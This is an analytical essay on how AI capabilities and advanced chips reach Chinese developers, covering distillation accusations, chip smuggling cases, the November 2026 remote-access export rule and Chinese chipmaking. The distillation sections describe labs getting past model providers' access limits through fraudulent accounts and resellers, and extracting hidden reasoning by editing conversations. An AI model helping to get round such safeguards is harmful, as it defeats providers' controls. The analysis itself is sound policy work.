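Other laboratories can use a published method without repeating the failed experiments behind it. They still need the data and the chips, and authors often leave out the small fixes that made the method work. Chinese researchers contribute a large share of this literature. In a sample of authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, the Carnegie Endowment found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

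An open-weight release transfers all of a model's abilities at once, and the developer can't take it back. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. But the download doesn't include the training data or the know-how, so the recipient can alter the model without being able to build its successor. Little capability now reaches China from the United States this way, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

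Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that published papers omit, including which promising ideas failed. In December 2025, for example, Tencent made the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu its chief AI scientist. Such knowledge goes out of date, and China seems to depend on it less than people assume. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

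A thief could steal either a finished model's weights or the methods used to make it. Stolen weights would provide all of the model's capabilities, but only to someone with the chips to run it, and the model would soon be outdated. Stolen methods might be worth more, because they would improve every later model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. It is hard to know how common such theft is, because a company may not notice it and has little reason to announce it.

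Sometimes developers in another country learn only that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, which reasoned at length before answering, and showed how much this improved its results. OpenAI hid the reasoning and said little about the training. Four months later DeepSeek published its own method with R1, and reported that one version had learned to reason by trial and reward, without worked examples. Knowing that the goal was reachable seems to have been nearly enough. However, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning, so DeepSeek may have had more information than that.

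### How distillation works

In the strict sense, distillation means training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" assigns to every possible next word. The companies that sell access to Claude and GPT don't reveal enough of those probabilities for this. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helped to build the open Olmo models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the word now usually describes something simpler. A developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains the student to predict them. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

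−Σ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

This sum is large when the student gives the teacher's words a low probability. Reducing it makes the student more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

Developers can improve a model with a small number of examples from another model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

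Copying a capability from another model costs a developer less than discovering it, because a model learning by trial and reward has to find a solution before it can learn from it. If a student model solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts for each success, while a teacher model that succeeds half the time produces a worked solution in about two. The student's developer also avoids paying for the research that made the teacher good.

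A teacher model can also write practice problems and grade the student model's answers. Lambert considers access to American models a substitute for chips, since a lab that can't get enough chips can pay for training data generated on someone else's.

But distillation has limits. A student model trained only on good answers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. It needs reinforcement learning on its own attempts to get that practice, and Lambert notes that generating those attempts takes most of the computing power. The student's developer also doesn't learn how to make a better teacher model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

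### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and says the laboratories used resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

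The numbers grew quickly from February to September. The table gives Anthropic's February figures and those EconoTimes reported from Anthropic's September update, which covered seven Chinese laboratories.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
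| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None reported | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Not given |
| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The White House took up the issue in April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In July he accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 with outputs from Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of those companies' strategy,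 according to CyberScoop.

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had answered publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, did respond in July, joking that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, the time between the public releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3.

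Xian counted from 1 July, but Anthropic first launched Fable 5 on 9 June. The dates in eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* suggest that access was restricted three days later. Even counting from June, Moonshot would have had little time to train on its answers, though a developer can add a teacher model's answers late in training. Anthropic also disclosed in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that one distillation campaign had used a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

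China's Commerce Ministry rejected the September accusations as groundless. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). According to Shen, several AI experts wrote on X that copyright doesn't cover a model's output. Lambert argues in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) that people should distinguish the technique, which is standard across the industry, from the fraud or hacking that some developers use to get access.

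### Is its role overstated?

Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens (pieces of words) between them, a substantial amount compared with the roughly 20 billion in the comparable dataset for Olmo 3. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the data would have cost between $2 million and $6 million. But using such data to improve a model is a research problem, and the wrong teacher model can make the model trained on its outputs worse. Lambert still didn't think distillation was crucial to these laboratories.

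The September figures weaken the part of his argument about scale. DeepSeek held about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July as Anthropic had reported in February. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they totaled at least 1.5 trillion tokens. Some of this traffic may have been ordinary work, such as writing code, rather than distillation, though it would still have helped Alibaba's engineers.

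His argument about training methods has held up better. After Kimi K3 appeared, Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today* that the teacher model's answers mainly help a student model get started in a new field. Developers then need a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning, and these later stages contribute more of the final performance than they used to. He thought Fable 5 had probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes the same point about reinforcement learning and adds that Chinese companies could pay experts in China to write the training examples, but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper.

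Both writers have worked for developers that train on other models' outputs, so they have an interest in the practice being seen as acceptable, while Anthropic has the opposite interest. Reuters' sources also disagreed. An American official said Washington believed industrial-scale distillation was the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data, AsiaOne reported.

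The number of exchanges with a teacher model doesn't show whether a laboratory depends on it, since a laboratory might use the teacher constantly and still manage without it. Better evidence would come from how well the laboratory's own model performs in areas where the teacher refuses to answer, or from what happens when the laboratory loses access.

### Kimi K3 and the questions Claude won't answer

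Moonshot's Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than at everyday coding. The Decoder suggests this is because Anthropic blocks requests for help with advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few examples of such attacks. The British and American testers had switched off those filters on the American models, so they measured skills in those models that Moonshot could not easily have copied.

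Filtering doesn't seem to explain the gap. It would leave Chinese models furthest behind in the areas that American companies filter, but GLM-5.2 trailed by less in cybersecurity, one of those areas, than it did overall. In software engineering, its widest gap was in translating programs from one language to another, which American companies have no reason to block. Kimi K3 also did relatively badly at very hard mathematics.

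Moonshot published no cybersecurity results for Kimi K3 and may have put less work into the model's hacking ability. That explanation fits the results at least as well as the distillation theory does.

### What happened when access tightened

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about suspected distillation campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Fudan University published a critical account of this, citing Bloomberg. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the U.S. government's own plans would frighten Chinese laboratories.

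Anthropic already encrypted the reasoning that Claude produces before an answer, because reasoning is especially useful for training. For its newer models, it then began to check whether developers had altered the earlier conversation, a common way of extracting the reasoning. The check applied first to accounts created from 31 August and then, with Claude Fable 5.2 in November, to everyone. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that some honest developers will have to rewrite software that edits or shortens long conversations. According to EconoTimes, the company said in October that its safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. This early estimate covers only Claude.

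The first sign of an effect came in late November. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). The company still hoped to release the model by the end of the year, but the new American rule on rented computing power could delay it until 2027.

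The chip rule took effect only on 19 November, so it is unlikely to explain much of the original delay. If the source is right, the safeguards delayed one large Z.ai model by a month or two. Meanwhile, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If so, the laboratory made progress with its own ideas. In the same article, Moonshot warned that losing rented chips could double the time between its major releases to a year.

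A few weeks is too short to tell whether the delay will last. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because large companies have their own data, such as ByteDance's videos. Z.ai's experience fits this prediction so far. A longer lag across several Chinese developers over the next few releases would suggest deeper dependence, although the chip rule will make the cause hard to identify.

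### What China gives back

Capabilities also flow out of China, mostly through undisputed channels. The American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 to remove its censorship and offered the result to customers, as ChinAI notes. In November 2025 Singapore's national AI programme released a model for South-East Asian languages based on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions were based on models from Meta and Google.

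Published Chinese methods have travelled just as well. In 2024 DeepSeek described a cheaper form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer *i* receives a score *r*ᵢ. Training then makes the answer more or less likely according to

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

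If two of eight answers are right and score 1 while the other six score 0, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The usual earlier method needed a second large model to predict the score an answer should get. DeepSeek used the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. The Allen Institute for AI, in Seattle, trained Olmo 3 with a version of this method.

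American companies' own rules encourage some of this borrowing. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, but a Western developer can legally learn from Moonshot's Kimi. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives Inkling, a model from a Western laboratory, as an example. If Moonshot did learn from Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have returned to the West through Kimi. Sequoia, which invests in AI companies, would like American ones to let developers learn from their models directly.

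The outward flow may shrink. Anthropic argued in *2028* that Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models to themselves.

### Which channels depend on the leader

Publishing less and slowing down would affect these channels differently.

| Channel | If American developers publish less | If American developers slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | Weakens slightly, since they already withhold their best methods | Weakens slightly, since universities and Chinese laboratories keep publishing |
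| Open-weight models | Changes little, since the strongest are Chinese | Changes little |
| Distillation | Continues as long as outsiders can use the models | Continues until the students have learned what they can |
| Movement of researchers | Becomes more valuable | Brings fewer new ideas |
| Theft | Becomes more tempting | Leaves less that is new to steal |
| News of what works | Continues as long as companies announce results | Weakens |

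Withholding models would slow the spread of AI capabilities more than withholding papers would. If only a developer's staff can use a model, outside customers can't distil it, and if the developer also keeps quiet about it, rivals don't learn what is possible. But the developer would lose the income from selling access, and other American companies would have to work with weaker models.

A slowdown in American AI progress would eventually cut off new material for distillation and theft. A laboratory six months behind would still have six months of American progress to absorb, and its own research would continue. Losing access to better teacher models would affect Z.ai sooner than ByteDance, and would hardly affect a laboratory whose main advantage is original work.

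## How restricted chips reach Chinese developers

Moonshot warned that losing rented chips could double the time between its releases, which suggests that Chinese developers still depend heavily on foreign hardware. Besides licensed purchases, they get it in three ways. They bought some chips before export rules covered them, get others through diversion (shipment to China without the required licence), and rent chips in data centres abroad. Renting was mostly legal until 19 November 2026, so a Chinese model trained on rented chips is evidence of a gap in the rules, not of smuggling.

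### Chips bought before a rule

In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including roughly 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. BIS restricted the A800 two months later, but buyers could keep the chips they already had, as with DeepSeek's H800s. The 100,000 A800s would have roughly the computing power of 32,000 H200s, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in three months.

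A stockpile of chips loses its value fairly quickly. If American developers triple their computing power every year and a Chinese company adds none, the company's computing power relative to theirs falls to a ninth of its starting level in two years.

### What prosecutors allege

The most detailed evidence of diversion comes from American criminal cases. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send American-assembled AI servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). One was Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, which is not a defendant. The indictment describes about $2.5 billion of server purchases in 2024 and 2025, according to Converge Digest. Prosecutors say that about $510 million worth of those servers went to China within a few weeks in spring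 2025, and that the defendants used false records and dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $510 million buys about 10,000 chips and $2.5 billion buys about 50,000. AI servers were generally cheaper in 2024 and 2025, so the real chip counts would be somewhat higher. If most of the servers reached China, this one case involved more chips than a developer needs for a 10^26 training run.

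A second indictment followed within two weeks, over an alleged plan to ship servers through Thailand. Nvidia told CRN that its checks had worked and that the would-be smugglers got no chips from it (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). That may be true of the second case, but it is little evidence about shipments nobody noticed. Yang (2026), in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, found evidence of the trade among the buyers.

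### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and rented the computing power to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

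The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei Shao as a defendant in the March case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). They allege that Shao paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, helped arrange their shipment to China, and hid the real buyers behind companies he controlled.

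American law enforcement had apparently never officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling before the Justice Department charged three tech executives, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Prosecutors say some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. No court has tested the allegations. Liaw is awaiting trial, and the department calls Shao and the third defendant fugitives, according to Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*.

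The Megaspeed case shows why it is difficult to estimate diversion and renting separately. Chips that stay in a Malaysian data centre are rented to a Chinese customer, while chips that somebody moves to China are diverted, but Nvidia's records show a sale to a company in Singapore in both cases. Adding Megaspeed's $12 billion to an estimate of diverted chips could therefore count some of them twice.

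Huang's account of chip diversion has changed. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taiwan that there was no evidence of it, and pointed out that Nvidia's largest systems weigh nearly two tons. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, he conceded that smuggling takes place but argued that Nvidia could hardly control it, because the leak was probably at its "customer's customer's customer", Oreskovic reports.

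Between those statements, Huang stepped down in November after reports of affairs, one reportedly with a former Megaspeed executive whom some American officials suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. He was back in his job by early December. According to Scribner, the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

### Estimating diversion from trade statistics

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence was mostly indirect.

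SemiAnalysis, Nanos and Patel's research firm, estimates a much larger amount, 1.5 gigawatts. If each chip needs 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The two estimates are not directly comparable, since the first covers one year and the second appears to be a running total.

SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips that leave factories with the number that appear in data centres outside China. The first number has been well above the second for years, and the firm infers that many of the missing chips are in China. A small error in either count makes a large difference to the gap. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia had shipped about 10 million AI chips by late 2025, so failing to count 5% of the installed ones would create a false gap of about 500,000. Chips waiting in warehouses would also add to the gap.

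Nanos and colleagues support their figure with customs records. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China, mainly because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

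The mismatch shows that many servers reach China through other countries, but not that they were shipped illegally. The customs category includes ordinary servers that need no licence. Licensed H200s would also add to the gap, because they have to pass through the United States. The ratio of 75 could be large simply because Taiwan ships very few servers directly to China.

The prices are better evidence. Servers traded through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Nanos and colleagues estimate that trade in what appear to be AI servers was worth at least about $11 billion that year. But an average price can't show which chip a particular server contains or whether its seller had a licence. Customs records can also miss diversion, since smugglers may mislabel servers or not declare them.

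At $400,000 a server, $11 billion buys about 220,000 chips, which would draw 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. Public statistics account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers and that outsiders cannot check. The firm benefits if people believe that diversion is large and that only its data can reveal it, but its customers would also punish it for a serious mistake.

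The table converts the dollar figures to chips at the same assumed price.

| Evidence | Reported amount | Approximate chips |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged diversion over a few weeks in 2025, in Converge Digest | $510 million | 10,000 |
| All server purchases in the same case | $2.5 billion | 50,000 |
| Center for a New American Security, diversion in 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips | 140,000 |
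| Trade statistics for 2026, from Nanos and colleagues | At least $11 billion | 220,000 |
| Megaspeed's deals, in Johnson | $12 billion | 240,000, some rented and some possibly diverted |
| SemiAnalysis's full estimate of diversion | More than 1.5 gigawatts | 750,000 to 1.1 million |

These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. The total number of diverted chips is probably in the hundreds of thousands and could be around a million, far more than the number of H200s China seems to have received under licence. Rented capacity is harder to estimate, but Megaspeed alone could have supplied Chinese customers with more than 100,000 chips.

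### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet is not an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that data centres could therefore serve customers in countries where sending the chips would have required a licence.

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates shipments of chips according to who will use them, though remote access itself still does not count as an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere abroad that will provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. American export law treats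 awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a seller can't avoid liability by not asking who will use the chips.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. That is a small fraction of the 32,000 needed for a 10^26 run, but enough for many smaller projects. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that share work as one system count together towards this threshold.

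The rule also applies if a data centre imports chips for local customers and later starts serving a large Chinese customer. Its owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews applications case by case.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. The commerce secretary can extend the licence requirement to more countries.

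The rule leaves several things open:

- **Recommendation systems.** Chinese retailers and social media companies can still rent chips for commercial recommender systems. The same chips can train language models, so the exemption works only if the data centre knows what its customer is running.
- **Data centres in the United States.** A chip that never leaves the country is not exported. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in America and use them from abroad.
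- **Older arrangements.** Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable.
- **The threshold.** BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the law firm expects the limit and the way of adding up linked sites to be major issues.

Congress is considering bills that would go further. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access even when there is no shipment or change of use to regulate. The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location.

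One proposed method of locating a chip measures how quickly it replies to a signal from a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in mainland China could not reply to a server in Singapore that fast. A slow reply is weaker evidence of a chip's location, because ordinary network delays could cause it. Tracking would help against diversion but not against renting, since a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

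### First effects and Beijing's response

The rule seems to have disrupted trade within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects.

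These reports show that companies expect BIS to enforce the rule, but they don't yet show that Chinese developers have lost much computing power. Existing data centres can keep serving them until February, and some of the halted servers may have been meant for local customers.

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, two days before the rule took effect (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026). The timing was awkward for both governments because President Trump was due to visit China that week (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026).

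### Does leakage show that the controls fail?

The controls may have partly worked even if many restricted chips reached China. Huang estimated the Chinese market at $50 billion. If Chinese companies would have spent that much without the controls, and $11 billion of servers were diverted to them in 2026, the controls kept out nearly four-fifths of what they wanted. The true share is probably lower, because $11 billion is a minimum and leaves out rented chips. SemiAnalysis also believes that the largest source of diverted chips is re-export from the United States.

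There is good evidence that enforcement was weak. The Commerce Department began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, but prosecutors filed no charges that mentioned it until December 2026. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that BIS restated in 2026 that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences, but let existing data centres keep using their chips until further notice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had blocked action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months. The Treasury and the National Security Council eventually wrote the November rule themselves, which McGuire, quoted by TechSpot, called unprecedented.

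Opponents of the controls can reply that enforcement will usually be weak. Chipmakers earn money from every sale, host countries want the data centres, and the department that polices exports also promotes American business. If those pressures persist, the fact that strict enforcement would have worked is a weak defence of the controls. That conclusion seems premature to me, though, because the United States has only just started trying to close the rental route.

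 The next year should provide a much better test than the last four did.

| What to watch in 2027 | If weak enforcement was the problem | If enforcement cannot stop the flow |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive servers reaching China through the five listed countries and others | The total falls and stays down | The total recovers within a few quarters as trade moves to unlisted countries |
| Price of restricted Nvidia chips inside China, compared with the American price | The difference grows | The difference barely changes |
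| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | They fall after 17 February | They move to new owners or places |
| Time between major Chinese releases | It lengthens, most of all for companies that rented their chips | It stays about the same |

The first two measures are the most useful because they track the chips themselves. Release dates also depend on distillation, which American companies began restricting at about the same time, and on the supply of Chinese chips. The number of licences also matters, because if BIS approves most applications from data centres with Chinese customers, rented capacity will not fall much, even if the rule could have reduced it.

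## Whether controls slow or speed Chinese chipmaking

If the new rule on rented chips works, Chinese developers will depend more on chips made in China. People disagree about whether the controls have slowed or sped up Chinese chipmaking.

Huawei is the best example for people who think the controls backfire. It was once among TSMC's largest customers and, with Apple, one of the first to use its 5-nanometre process, according to SemiAnalysis. The controls cut off that supply in late 2020. Three years later Huawei was selling phones with chips from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Huawei would probably not have chosen SMIC's inferior process if it could still order from TSMC, so the controls gave SMIC a customer it could not have won otherwise. They also gave the Chinese government a reason to spend more on the chip industry.

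Supporters of the controls reply that customers and subsidies don't give China EUV machines or the years of practice needed to run a chip factory well. They expect China to spend heavily and still make too few chips, each worse than its American equivalent.

Both sides can be right, because the controls could raise the Chinese-made share of the chips China uses while reducing the total computing power of the chips China makes.

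### Design

Chip design is probably China's strongest step in chipmaking. Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, has only about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, according to Epoch AI. But much of that gap comes from the factories and memory available to Huawei, and its designers have been good at working around the limits of both.

Huawei split the Ascend 950 into two products, one for each stage of running a language model. The 950PR is for processing the user's text, which takes a lot of arithmetic but can be done with slower memory that China can make in quantity. The 950DT is for generating the answer piece by piece. It uses the scarce high-bandwidth memory, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each piece.

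Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does. Its current product connects 384 and its next connects 8,192, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This partly makes up for the weakness of each chip. However, Huawei can't give all 8,192 chips a full-speed connection to each other, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips.

The state-run Global Times reported that Huawei had brought its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to early 2027 (Ma, 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). Among Huawei's Chinese rivals, Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E roughly matches Nvidia's H20 in computing power, but Tom's Hardware puts its memory speed at less than a quarter of the H20's.

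### Manufacture and yields

SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips fits. SMIC reaches this density by exposing each layer several times with DUV machines, and every extra exposure can cause an error.

Errors matter more for large chips. If defects fall at random with density *D*, the probability that a piece of silicon of area *A* has none is

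*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and a 70% yield (the share of chips that work). At the same defect density, the formula gives a yield of 18% for a piece of silicon of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's previous AI chip, and 35% for a piece of 400 square millimetres, the size in the Ascend 950. Shrinking the silicon therefore roughly doubled the yield, which helps explain why Huawei's new chip is less powerful than its old one. The 70% is an assumption, but the results seem plausible because Tom's Hardware reports that about one in five Cambricon chips works.

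SMIC can probably make enough processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips, even with poor yields. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China produces fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers and wants to reach 100,000 within one to two years. A wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, of which about 50 would work, and each Ascend chip needs two. If the current figure is 20,000 wafers a month and SMIC made only Ascend dies, that would be enough for about 6 million chips a year, far more than Huawei will make in 2026.

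Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put SMIC's advanced capacity much higher, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, but they agreed that processors would stop being the bottleneck.

### Memory

The bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million memory stacks before the December 2024 controls took full effect. Samsung supplied 7 million of those in the month between the announcement and the deadline. An Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

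CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is trying to replace the imports. In October 2026 its version of HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, had a yield of 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and performed more like the previous generation (Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, citing Reuters). By 7 December a Korean newspaper had reported an analysis that CXMT had begun mass production with a 40% yield (장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*). Less than two weeks earlier, Downing (2026) had written in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume.

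Yield can improve this quickly because small gains in each layer compound. If a stack has eight layers and fails when any one of them does, a 25% yield means each layer succeeds 84% of the time. Raising that rate to 89% gives a 40% yield, and raising it to 96% gives about 70%.

For now the shortage is severe. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese chip companies raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in early December Huawei asked prospective buyers of the Ascend 960DT to find their own HBM. Huawei's researchers plan to present a custom memory design at a conference in February, but getting from a paper to a supply of memory would take much more work.

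### Lithography tools

SMIC makes its advanced chips with imported machines. Patel and colleagues note that ASML can still sell China a DUV model that can make 7-nanometre chips, even to some SMIC sites. Chinese companies also learn roughly what a new rule will cover before it takes effect, and they order years' worth of equipment while they still can. The Netherlands and Japan have often matched American rules late or not at all, which gives these companies more time to stockpile.

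This makes it hard to measure progress by tool purchases. A surge could mean that the controls have stimulated investment, or that companies have bought next year's machines early. Machines that have arrived also may not be producing yet. SMIC's management warned that some equipment it had already acquired might not reach full production in 2026, according to Newswav's *SMIC to add wafer capacity to meet strong chip demand*.

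DUV machines also need ongoing maintenance and spare parts. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to restrict servicing as well as sales. Restricting servicing could affect the machines China has already stockpiled, which a sales ban does not.

China is working on its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML needed well over a decade to get from its first prototypes to machines ready for mass production. China may need less time because it knows that the method works and can hire people who have done it before. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have usable machines until after 2030.

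### Where the 4% comes from

Anthropic's *2028* paper cites an analysis which found that Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match the high case in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many, and its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic doesn't mention this, although the lower figures would have supported its argument better.

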